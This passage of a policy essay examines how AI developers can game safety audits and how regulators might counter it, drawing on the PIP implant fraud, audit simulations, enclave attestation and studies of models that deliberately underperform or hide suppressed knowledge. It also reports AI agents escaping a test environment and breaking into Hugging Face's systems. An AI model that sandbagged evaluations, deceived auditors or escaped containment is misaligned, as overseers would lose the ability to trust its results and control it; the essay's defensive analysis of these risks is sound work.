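The inspectors' calculation about the nine tonnes suggests a check that is harder for companies to prepare for. AFSSAPS recommended that inspectors compare the raw materials a company buys with the products it makes, and check the prices it pays, since a very low price may mean a worse material. A company that is cheating has to falsify several sets of records consistently to pass. An AI authority could compare a developer's account of its tests with the bills for the computing power those tests used.

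### What the courts and the EU required

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A court ruled against the company in 2013, and TÜV's lawyer replied that it had "strictly conformed to the regulations in force", according to Medical Xpress. In 2015 a court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it, but in October 2018 the Court of Cassation ordered a retrial, as Hielard and Taix (2018) report. In the criminal case, prosecutors treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's deception. Mas was sentenced to four years in prison in December 2013, according to RAPS's *Executives of Company Accused of Pulling Wool Over Eyes of EU Regulators* (2013).

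A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV for €40,000 and argued that it would have discovered the fraud by reading PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) found that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left national law to decide when a patient could claim damages.

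Under that standard, closer checks require evidence that may come only from closer checks. Who receives the evidence also matters. In PIP's case, the surgeon wrote to AFSSAPS, which did not have TÜV's annual reports.

The European Commission had already issued new rules in September 2013 requiring notified bodies to make random unannounced audits of factories and check whether the manufacturer had substituted or adulterated its raw materials, according to Medical Xpress. Checking the materials is at least as useful as making the visit a surprise, since an inspector who arrives without warning but reads only the prepared file will learn little. Pharma Intelligence's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the 2017 judgment left the need for unannounced audits uncertain, although the judges were interpreting the law as it stood before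 March 2010.

### A simulation of repeated audits

The PIP case shows how one company escaped detection, but a single case cannot show which kinds of check would have caught which kinds of deception. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tests several kinds of check against several kinds of deception in a simulation, using only synthetic data.

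A company reports a rate between 0 and 1 twelve times, which at one report every six months would take six years. The rate could be the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses, so higher is better. The true rate moves a little at random between reports. The auditor first commits to a policy for choosing which reports to check, and the company then commits to a way of reporting. Besides an honest company, Burnat and Davidson simulate five kinds of misreporting:

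- *Delay*: the company reports the rate from two rounds earlier.
- *Drift*: it always adds 0.05 to the true rate.
- *Cherry-pick*: it makes five estimates and reports the highest.
- *Attrition*: when the true rate falls below 0.40, it adds 0.05 and bases the report on 100 cases instead of 1,000.
- *Off-audit drift*: it reports honestly when it expects an audit and adds 0.05 the rest of the time.

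The auditor can follow one of five policies. It can audit one report, every third report, or four reports drawn at random. It can also audit every third report and reject any report based on fewer than 500 cases. Under the last policy, escalation, it plans two audits but checks every later report once it sees a gap of more than 0.04.

An audited report fails if

|*r* − *m*| > *ε* + 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

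Here *r* is the reported rate, *m* the true rate, *n* the number of cases behind the report, and *ε* any extra tolerance the auditor allows. The square-root term is a margin for sampling error, which protects honest companies when a small sample differs from the true rate by chance.

### Too little evidence per check

The margin also protects dishonest companies, and it is widest for companies that supply the least evidence. Suppose the true rate is 0.35, the company reports 0.40, and the extra tolerance is zero.

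| Cases behind the report | Allowed gap | Misreport of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.030 | Fails |
| 500 | 0.043 | Fails |
| 100 | 0.096 | Passes |

The misreport passes whenever the company uses fewer than 369 cases. More frequent audits would not help, since each would apply the same rule to an equally small sample. Requiring a minimum sample size stops this misreport from passing. In the simulation, a minimum of 500 cases exposed Attrition at the first audit, but a company that meets the minimum can still exaggerate by up to 0.043.

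The minimum also excludes honest reports from services with few users. An authority could exempt small services, but a large developer might then divide its users among several products to qualify. Burnat and Davidson suggest looking at how a company's sample size changes over time, since a sudden drop from 1,000 cases to 100 is more suspicious than a steady 100.

If the auditor tolerates an extra 0.05 to avoid arguments over small differences, the same misreport passes even with 1,000 cases.

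### Checks that the company can see coming

The next table shows the average number of reports the auditor received before the first one that failed. In the last column, the auditor picks four of the twelve reports at random without telling the company which.

| What the company does | Every third report | Every third report, minimum 500 cases | Escalation | Random and private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
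| Always adds 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Adds 0.05 and cuts the sample to 100 | Never fails | 2 | Never fails | Never fails |
| Is honest when it expects an audit, otherwise adds 0.05 | Never fails | Never fails | Never fails | 2.1 |

(Burnat and Davidson ran the small-sample case only with a disclosed random schedule, but that company ignores the schedule, so secrecy would make no difference.)

A random audit schedule does not protect against gaming if the auditor publishes it. Off-audit drift went undetected under every policy while the company knew the dates. When the auditor kept the dates private, the company could only guess them, and the auditor caught the drift in all 30 runs.

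Keeping audit choices secret works best against companies that misreport habitually. If the auditor privately chooses four of twelve reports, a company that exaggerates in only one has a 67 per cent chance that the auditor won't check that report. The chance of escape falls to 25 per cent with three exaggerated reports and 3 per cent with six. A developer that needs one good result to get a permit is like the company that exaggerates once, and it usually knows when the test will take place because it has applied for it. Surprise checks are therefore more useful after release.

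Escalation limits the damage once the auditor has noticed something. Against constant exaggeration, it was slower than auditing every third report because it started with fewer planned audits, but it then checked everything. The number of unaudited misreported rounds fell from eight to four. Against the small-sample trick, the auditor noticed the gap and increased its audits to eight, but all eight reports passed. A company that was honest on the planned audit dates never aroused suspicion.

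More checks also produce more false alarms. An honest company with 1,000 cases per report failed at least one of its four audits in 16.5 per cent of runs, through sampling error alone. If a single failure suspended a permit, about one honest company in six would lose its permit over the six years. A stricter threshold for failing an audit reduced the false-alarm rate to 4 per cent, but the auditor then needed 4.2 reports instead of 2.7 to catch the company that reported the best of five estimates.

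The simulated auditor has an unrealistic advantage because it always knows the true rate, whereas two honest teams testing a real AI model can disagree by much more than 0.05. The simulated companies also never learn from an audit and face no costs or penalties, so the results cannot show which strategy would be profitable or how often real companies use any of them. The results do show that auditing more often and demanding more evidence solve different problems.

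### No check after approval

The AI Act will require providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and several American bills would require someone to report imminent dangers. The PIP case shows why such reports may come late. AFSSAPS counted the following reports about PIP's silicone implants from surgeons and other health professionals.

| Period | Reports | Of which ruptures |
|---|---|---|
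| 2000–2003 | 30 | 10 |
| 2004–2006 | 27 | 13 |
| 2007 | 8 | 6 |
| 2008 | 34 | 21 |
| 2009 | 41 | 29 |

The 2008 rise in PIP's rupture rate was harder to see at the time than it looks in hindsight. The agency needed sales figures to work out the rate, and it did not analyse the 2008 data until the middle of 2009. Before the rise, PIP's rate looked similar to that of other manufacturers. From 2004 to 2006, most of the reports that reached the agency came from PIP itself.

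Many ruptures had also gone unreported. After AFSSAPS suspended the implants in March 2010, it received eleven times as many reports in 21 months as in the previous nine years, many of them about ruptures from 2008 or 2009. A low number of reported incidents can therefore mean that people did not bother to report, or did not know their case was part of a pattern. AFSSAPS wanted one simple form, one national website and a reply to everyone who reports.

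An AI authority would have the same difficulty with rates. Fifty reports of dangerous advice is a much higher rate for a chatbot with 10,000 users than for one with 100 million, and the developer holds the usage figures. The authority would also need raw records, because a company's own reports can omit the most important fact, as Cruise's first two crash reports did. The 72-hour reports in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill could work for a sudden emergency, but a slow rise in smaller harms like PIP's would not trigger them.

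### Dependence on what the company discloses

Outsiders and insiders often notice what routine checks miss. A surgeon, a denunciation and a photograph led AFSSAPS to investigate PIP. Independent road tests exposed Volkswagen's cheating, and California's motor vehicle department learned from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. These three scandals are a biased sample, because frauds that ordinary audits stop early seldom become famous. They still suggest that a supervisor should have sources of information the company does not control.

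Employees are the most promising source because they may know about a discarded bad result or a version tuned for the test, which a certificate wouldn't show. Some of PIP's employees knew that the implants were substandard, according to testimony to French police that Reuters saw and Dawn published. The California and Illinois laws on frontier models both include rules for whistleblowers.

Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation doesn't help if nobody acts on their warnings. In 1996 an anonymous informant sent the French authorities documents about PIP, which led to an inspection and to extra surveillance that lasted only until 1997. In 2008 and 2009 one surgeon wrote to AFSSAPS repeatedly and received no answer, which the agency itself criticised in its review. A law that protects whistleblowers therefore also needs to give somebody the job of answering them and the power to inspect what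 they describe.

Anthropic and OpenAI offered another source of information in September 2026, when they promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could watch how a developer prepares for a test, ask staff about an odd result, and see versions of a model that never reach outside testers. That would be a large improvement on the three days Apollo Research had to test GPT-6 Astra.

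However, being on the premises is not enough, as the inspectors at PIP discovered when the labels disappeared. An embedded evaluator would need to be free to open records without asking for each one and to publish findings the company dislikes. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The company could also end the arrangement, and an evaluator who fears losing access has much the same incentive to be lenient as an auditor who fears losing a client.

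These promises are voluntary, as is the White House Accord that both companies signed later that month. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

Evaluators' access to AI models already depends on good relations with developers. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that METR gets early access to models at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as computing credits from the companies it works with, while groups without such relationships often cannot get full access to models and training data.

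### Too few qualified staff

The main American body for testing AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. The administration changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the autumn of 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News.

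CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, then dismissed him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director. The centre still had no permanent head in November. Hyperdimensional also mentions reports that the centre's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model and could not even communicate with other agencies. That account is second-hand and comes from a critic of the administration's policy.

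The centre also lacks the authority to demand access to models. It tests them under voluntary agreements with developers, which it extended in May to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway objects that the centre describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, an odd role for an independent evaluator. The voluntary agreements have let the centre begin work without waiting for Congress, but a developer that expects a bad result can decline, and the centre cannot penalise it for doing so.

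In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish or neglect, but would not by itself supply the staff.

Since then the centre has moved closer to the White House. In October, Reuters cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the administration had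 asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

Supporters think this could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, both of which it needs. Critics fear officials could alter or tone down its findings to please the industry. The public cannot easily tell which is happening, because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Publishing the results would let outside researchers notice an error or a suspiciously mild conclusion, at no cost to the centre's budget. The centre would still have to withhold details that could help an attacker.

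Money alone may not solve the shortage. Most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70 per cent of new PhDs in AI go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway. She proposes independent institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computing power and stable funding from government and philanthropy, but these would take years to build.

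The Federation of American Scientists would start with existing organisations such as MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory, two of the federally funded research centres in its proposal. They have secure facilities and staff experienced in AI and cybersecurity, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources, and the June executive order gives the government only 30 days.

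## Which test designs are harder to game?

An authority with few qualified staff can still choose tests that are harder to game. Six designs help, each against some of the gaming methods described earlier.

| Design | Gaming it makes harder | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, regularly replaced questions | Training on the test | The developer may record each question once a tester asks it |
| Several independent teams | A weak or lenient test | Teams with similar methods miss the same things |
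| Registration before the test | Reporting the best run, or choosing the scoring rule afterwards | A narrow plan can stop testers from following up a surprise |
| Scoring equivalent versions together | Good behaviour on some wordings only | Versions that nobody listed |
| Access to internals, documents and staff | Altered answers, unreported tests | Unfamiliar kinds of deception |
| Strong elicitation, including retraining | Hiding a dangerous ability | It can overstate the danger of the product |

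### Secret and regularly replaced questions

A developer can't train its model on questions it has never seen, so secret questions prevent the kind of preparation that more than doubled a model's win rate in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

Testers can also use secret questions to estimate how much preparation has inflated a score. Suppose an authority writes 1,000 dangerous questions, publishes a random 500 and keeps the rest secret. A model then refuses 95 per cent of the published questions and 88 per cent of the secret ones. Because the split was random, the two sets are unlikely to differ much in difficulty. The gap of seven percentage points is about four times its standard error, so luck is a poor explanation. The gap doesn't prove that the developer meant to game the test, since published questions can get into training data by accident.

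When testers query a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can log the secret test questions, so the authority has to keep replacing them. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure test environments where the developer can neither watch nor influence the tests. OpenMined has tried its PySyft software for this purpose with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in production.

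New questions take up experts' time and make this year's scores harder to compare with last year's. Outsiders can't check whether a secret question is any good. A fresh set of questions from the same artificial setting may be no better a guide to ordinary use than the old set. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific settings tested.

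### More than one team

In the earlier example of certifier shopping, each of three certifiers wrongly passed 10 per cent of unsafe systems. A developer that needed a certificate from only one of them got an unsafe system through 27 per cent of the time. If all three had to pass the system, the figure would be 0.1 per cent.

Refusing permission whenever any one of three teams fails a system would penalise some honest developers. If each team independently fails 5 per cent of safe systems by mistake, about 14 per cent will fail at least one test. The authority could investigate when the teams disagree instead of refusing permission automatically.

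The 0.1 per cent figure also holds only if the teams make independent mistakes, which is doubtful. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried 11 ways of drawing suppressed knowledge out of 65 versions of a language model. Three patterns explained 89 per cent of the variation in how well the methods worked. The 11 methods therefore amount to far fewer than 11 independent tests, and teams that use the same tools probably miss the same problems. Variety helped somewhat when the researchers used four attack results to predict a model's worst result under hostile prompts. Including methods that alter the model itself raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

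### Deciding the rules before the test

Registration requires testers to file a plan before they start and report every run afterwards. The plan gives the version to be tested, the metric, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the pass mark. In the earlier example, a system slightly below the pass mark had a 72 per cent chance of passing if the developer could report the best of five measurements, but a 23 per cent chance with one registered measurement.

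A developer can still rehearse in private. If it uses the same model and the questions are drawn afresh each time, a lucky rehearsal doesn't improve its chances in the official run. But rehearsal helps if the developer uses it to choose among variants or learn the questions, so registration works best when the questions are secret.

Registering the scoring rule would also have settled in advance which of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol counted, 11.3 hours or 71 hours. It wouldn't have made either estimate accurate, but it would have prevented anyone from choosing the more convenient one after seeing both.

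The case for registering AI safety tests rests mainly on this kind of arithmetic, not on trials. Selecting the best results is common in honest research too. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) plot the best of 64 experimental runs for each combination of auditor resources. They disclose this and also report averages, so readers can allow for the selection.

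A plan agreed with the developer can also restrict the tester too much. In July 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was done by three researchers over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. An authority could avoid this by registering a fixed core of tests and letting testers pursue anything else they notice, as long as they report the two parts separately.

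### Scoring equivalent versions together

A developer can sometimes improve a score by changing the wording or presentation of something harmful. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this in recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos people see. In the paper's model, an auditor's software gives each item a harm score between 0 and 1. The auditor averages the scores, weighted by how often the platform recommends each item, and approves the platform if the average stays within a fixed limit.

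The platform can replace a harmful post with an equally harmful version whose new caption gets it a lower score from the software. The average score falls, but people see as much harmful material as before.

The repair groups equivalent versions before the audit and gives every version in a group the highest score that any of them receives, so swapping one for another doesn't change the score. Of the repairs that stop this swapping and never lower a score, this one raises scores the least.

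It also gives the auditor a guarantee, whatever the platform chooses to recommend. The harmful share of recommendations is at most the measured average divided by the lowest score of any harmful group, plus an allowance for labelling errors:

*H* ≤ *M*/*α* + *η*

Here *H* is the true harmful share, *M* is the repaired average, and *α* is the lowest repaired score among the harmful groups. *η* is the largest share of recommendations that could go to wrongly labelled items.

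Burnat and Davidson's example has three harmful posts, each in an original and a disguised version, and four harmless ones. The repaired scores of the harmful posts are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, so *α* is 0.85. With a budget of 0.20 and no labelling errors, the harmful share can't exceed 0.20/0.85, or 0.235. Under the original metric, the lowest-scoring harmful version gets 0.10, so the same calculation gives a bound of 0.20/0.10, or 2.0, which doesn't restrict the harmful share because no share can be more than 1.

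They also calculated what a platform would do if it wanted as much benefit to itself (such as watch time) as the budget allowed.

| Scoring rule, at a budget of 0.20 | Guaranteed ceiling on harmful share | Harmful share the platform chooses | Benefit to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version separately | 2.0 (no information) | 100% | 0.820 |
| Average of the group | 0.421 | 14.6% | 0.683 |
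| Highest in the group | 0.235 | 7.4% | 0.672 |

Under the original metric, the platform recommends only a disguised harmful post and still passes. Repairing the metric reduces the platform's benefit by about 18 per cent. In 500 randomly generated catalogues, the average harmful share was 100 per cent under the original metric and 11.6 per cent under the repaired one.

All of these scores are synthetic, including those in an example whose groups came from a real test of hate-speech detectors. The guarantee can also become useless. If the software gives every version of one harmful post a score of 0.05 or less, the ceiling rises to at least 4. If the auditor wrongly labels one harmful item as safe, the platform can send all its traffic to that item, so high average agreement among labellers is not enough. The auditor also has to know the versions in advance.

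The idea could carry over to chatbots, though the inequality would not automatically carry over with it. Suppose testers ask 100 dangerous questions in five wordings each, and the model answers one wording of 20 questions and refuses everything else. If each wording is scored separately, the model fails on 4 per cent of them. If one bad answer fails the whole group, it fails on 20 per cent of the questions. Scoring by group would expose a model that refuses a question but answers a paraphrase. The pass mark would need adjusting, because a model that slips at random on 1 per cent of answers would fail about 5 per cent of the groups.

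### What deeper access adds

Tests like these need only questions and answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that serious audits need more, and distinguish four kinds of access:

- *Black-box*: the auditor sends queries and sees the outputs.
- *Grey-box*: the auditor also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible words.
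- *White-box*: the auditor can inspect everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while answering), and can fine-tune it, which means training it further.
- *Outside-the-box*: the auditor sees code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results.

Casper and colleagues argue that a model has too many possible inputs for anyone to test more than a tiny fraction, so an auditor who can only query it can find failures but can't rule them out. The auditor also can't separate the model from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the tested answers without repairing the underlying fault. White-box access allows more efficient searches for failures, and documents can reveal shortcuts in development or tests that the developer never mentioned. The paper reviews existing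 research and reports no new experiments, so it doesn't show how much more a real audit would catch with this extra access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the necessary minimum because it gives direct evidence of how the system behaves, works for any type of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The dispute is mostly about when black-box testing alone is enough.

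Goyal and colleagues give the best available answer, from November 2026. They trained small detectors to do three audit tasks, varying each detector's size, its number of queries and how much of the model it could see. For the last two tasks, they measured how often a detector ranked a bad answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Audit task | What access to internals added | What more queries added |
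|---|---|---|
| Measuring unequal treatment of two groups | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger detectors |
| Spotting answers that the developer had swapped | From 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Nothing without internals; with them, gains up to about 100 queries |
| Spotting a language model's lies | The first internal layer added 0.13 on average | About 0.17 without internals, 0.06 with them |

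The second task is the closest to gaming. In it, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. No number of queries helped an auditor who saw only the final answer, because the model could well have given the swapped answer. Unequal treatment, by contrast, is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so an auditor can measure it well with enough queries.

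For lies, most of the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, so a developer might not have to give access to the whole model. But detectors trained on one kind of lie did much worse on others. With full access and the most training examples, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind used in training to 0.67 on new kinds, and for one new kind it was close to chance on two of the models. Extra training examples often made this slightly worse. An auditor who reports 99 per cent detection may therefore have tested only the kinds of lie that the detector was trained on.

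The swapped-answer test used 1,500 very small programs with five inputs each, not frontier models. Its developer did not try to fake the internal activations, which would be harder to do consistently than changing an answer. The auditor still needs separate proof that the activations come from the right model.

A certificate should also describe the testers' access to the model in plain words, because the labels for access are used inconsistently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts it as grey-box.

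### Finding the most a model can do

A safety test based on prompts gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because somebody with a better prompt may find a dangerous ability that the testers missed. An authority deciding on a permit needs a credible upper bound, and changing the model is one way to get closer to one.

Che and colleagues tested this with versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small downloadable model. They used eight methods to suppress its knowledge of biology that could help someone do harm, then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven techniques. Five searched for effective prompts, and six tampered with the model by altering its activations or changing its weights, for instance through fine-tuning. The table gives the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of the suppressed knowledge.

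| Version of the model | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Suppression method with the best overall rating | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Method with the second-best rating | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Method most resistant to tampering | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Suppose a permit required a score below 50 per cent. The best version from each of the eight methods would pass if testers used only prompts. After tampering, seven of them would fail, and the eighth would still pass but had trouble writing fluent text. The best-rated method apparently hid most of the knowledge rather than removing it.

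The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 versions. The researchers then ran an attack from the UK AI Security Institute that only those affiliated with the institute knew beforehand. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack in 60 versions but did worse in the other five, so it gave a cautious estimate for most versions but not a guaranteed upper limit. Fine-tuning also tended to beat prompts in a smaller experiment with nine models trained to refuse harmful requests. Every model in both experiments came from the same small Llama model, so the figures may not hold for larger or different models.

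Taylor and colleagues found a similar advantage in their exercise with deliberately underperforming models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in all of them. It sometimes also improved models that weren't underperforming deliberately, which is one reason the testers wrongly accused some of them.

The authority issuing a permit may not need to know whether the model was hiding abilities, though. It can base the decision on the model's score after training, so the developer gains nothing if the model hides them. The training has to resemble the test, because practice on other tasks did not reliably remove the underperformance. Testers therefore need correct examples of the dangerous task itself, which for some weapons work they may not be able to obtain or handle safely. Taylor and colleagues also warn that the training may work less well on real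 models with their own reasons to underperform than on artificial ones.

A high score after fine-tuning can exaggerate the danger of a product. If customers can use a model only through the developer's servers and can't retrain it, they may never reach the ability that the testers brought out. The same score is a realistic warning for a model that anyone can download. An authority could set one limit for the product as sold and another for the model after tampering, and rely more on the second when the model's weights are public or poorly guarded.

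Testers also need a common standard of effort, or a developer could choose a laboratory that puts little effort into fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks, defences and scoring methods in one toolkit, and measures both harmfulness and general ability after tampering. A regulator could name such a toolkit in a registered test plan. Developers could then train their models specifically to resist the published attacks, so testers would have to keep some attacks secret.

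### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and test methods into four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | Typical audit | What the auditor can conclude | What can still escape | Feasible when? (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months; queries to several versions, some internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in one system | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Already |
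| 2, moderate | Months; some model internals, test logs, interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules, in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, records and staff | Most concealment, including major secret training runs, would have come to light | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
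| 4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, surprise inspections, hardware checks | The company's claims hold even if it is trying to deceive the auditors | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

Level 1 is the recommended minimum for frontier AI, and level 2 is the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At level 2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, which can expose cherry-picked results, but the auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

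That assumption fits a permit poorly, because a permit gives companies a strong incentive to cut corners. Brundage and colleagues suggest the higher levels for such situations, but an authority that required certificates today would have to rely on audits designed mainly to catch mistakes and negligence.

Outside reviews in 2026 were often shorter than is typical even for level 1. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six. Embedded evaluators could have much more time. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but said in September that it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

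### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies have good reasons to limit access. A leaked model could help competitors, and criminals could remove its safeguards. Even ordinary queries carry some risk, since outsiders have used them to extract training data and copy a model's abilities.

Casper and colleagues propose three protections against leaks. An auditor could run tests through an interface that allows work on the model's weights without letting anyone copy them. For more sensitive work, the auditor could sit in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Contracts could punish leaks, as they do in financial auditing. The interface is the least certain of the three, because some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the model, and designing an interface that is both flexible and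 secure remains a research problem. They also point out that AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers, who may carry more secrets to a rival than an auditor would.

Protections against leaks can weaken the audit. In October 2026 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators publish. One measure under discussion would have company employees watch the evaluators work. This might prevent a leak, but it would also let the company learn the secret tests. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and what they published. With new evaluation firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports but did redact confidential information,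 and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Redactions are hardest to judge when the same information is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a training method may be valuable to a rival and also explain why a model deceives its users. The public report could omit the method, provided that an authority sees the full text and can overrule the redaction.

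Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company that refuses to open its model to an auditor could offer more queries or computing power instead. Their results show that this trade would be reasonable in a test for unequal treatment, but would not serve an auditor who suspects that the company is altering answers.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They call these figures loose. For a developer just above Illinois's threshold of $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. For a company with $5 million in revenue it would be 20 per cent, which is a strong argument against requiring the same audit of every developer. Registration costs very little by comparison, and an authority could require it of small developers as well as large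 ones.

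## How can it be shown that the released model is the tested one?

Even a thorough audit examines a system only for a limited time, and the developer can change the system afterwards. The certificate applies to certain weights and to the instructions, filters and tools around them, none of which customers can see. Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that developers often modify a model after outside evaluators test it and before customers get it. A company can also save money by quantising the model (storing its weights with less precision) or by sending some questions to a cheaper model.

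### What a hash can and cannot show

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and the same file always gives the same string. For example, a toy model might have three weights, 4, 7 and 2. A simple hash function could multiply them by 1, 10 and 100, add the results to get 274, and take the remainder after dividing by 97, which is 80. If the developer changes the 7 to an 8, the hash becomes 90, so anyone who wrote down 80 during the test can tell that the model has changed.

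This toy function is easy to cheat, because the weights 0, 8 and 0 also give 80. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 make it practically impossible to find a second file with the same hash.

If the developer offers the model for download, anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the certificate. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, a published hash proves very little, because the developer can publish the tested model's hash while its servers run something else. To rule that out, the machine that answers customers has to hash the model it is running and report the result in a form the developer can't forge.

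### From the test to the customer's answer

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can show that the released model is the tested one. It is a protected part of a processor that runs code its operator cannot read or alter. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into the enclave and signs the hash with a secret key that never leaves the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the recipient. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the hash must match software the recipient trusts, and the attestation must include a fresh value from the recipient, so that nobody can reuse an old one.

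Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to link a safety test to the answers that customers later receive:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and on the software that runs and scores them.
2. An enclave starts from published software, creates a pair of encryption keys, and issues an attestation that contains the public key. The private key stays inside.
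3. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the model for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test.
4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area where neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the enclave. It produces one overall result.
5. The enclave signs a statement that binds together the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the result. It publishes the statement in a public log and shuts down.
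6. To serve customers, the developer loads the model into another enclave, which has fetched the statement from the log. This enclave hashes the model and stops if the hash doesn't match.
7. A customer sends an encrypted question and gets back the answer with a signed statement linking the model, the question, the answer and the test result.

The signature in step 5 has to cover the result as well as the hashes, or somebody could attach a better score to a genuine statement. The arrangement also hides the weights from the auditor and the secret test questions from the developer, who could otherwise record the questions as testers asked them.

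### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small downloadable model, quantised to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model without an enclave and a more precise version on a graphics processor, the type of chip that normally runs AI models. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

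| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

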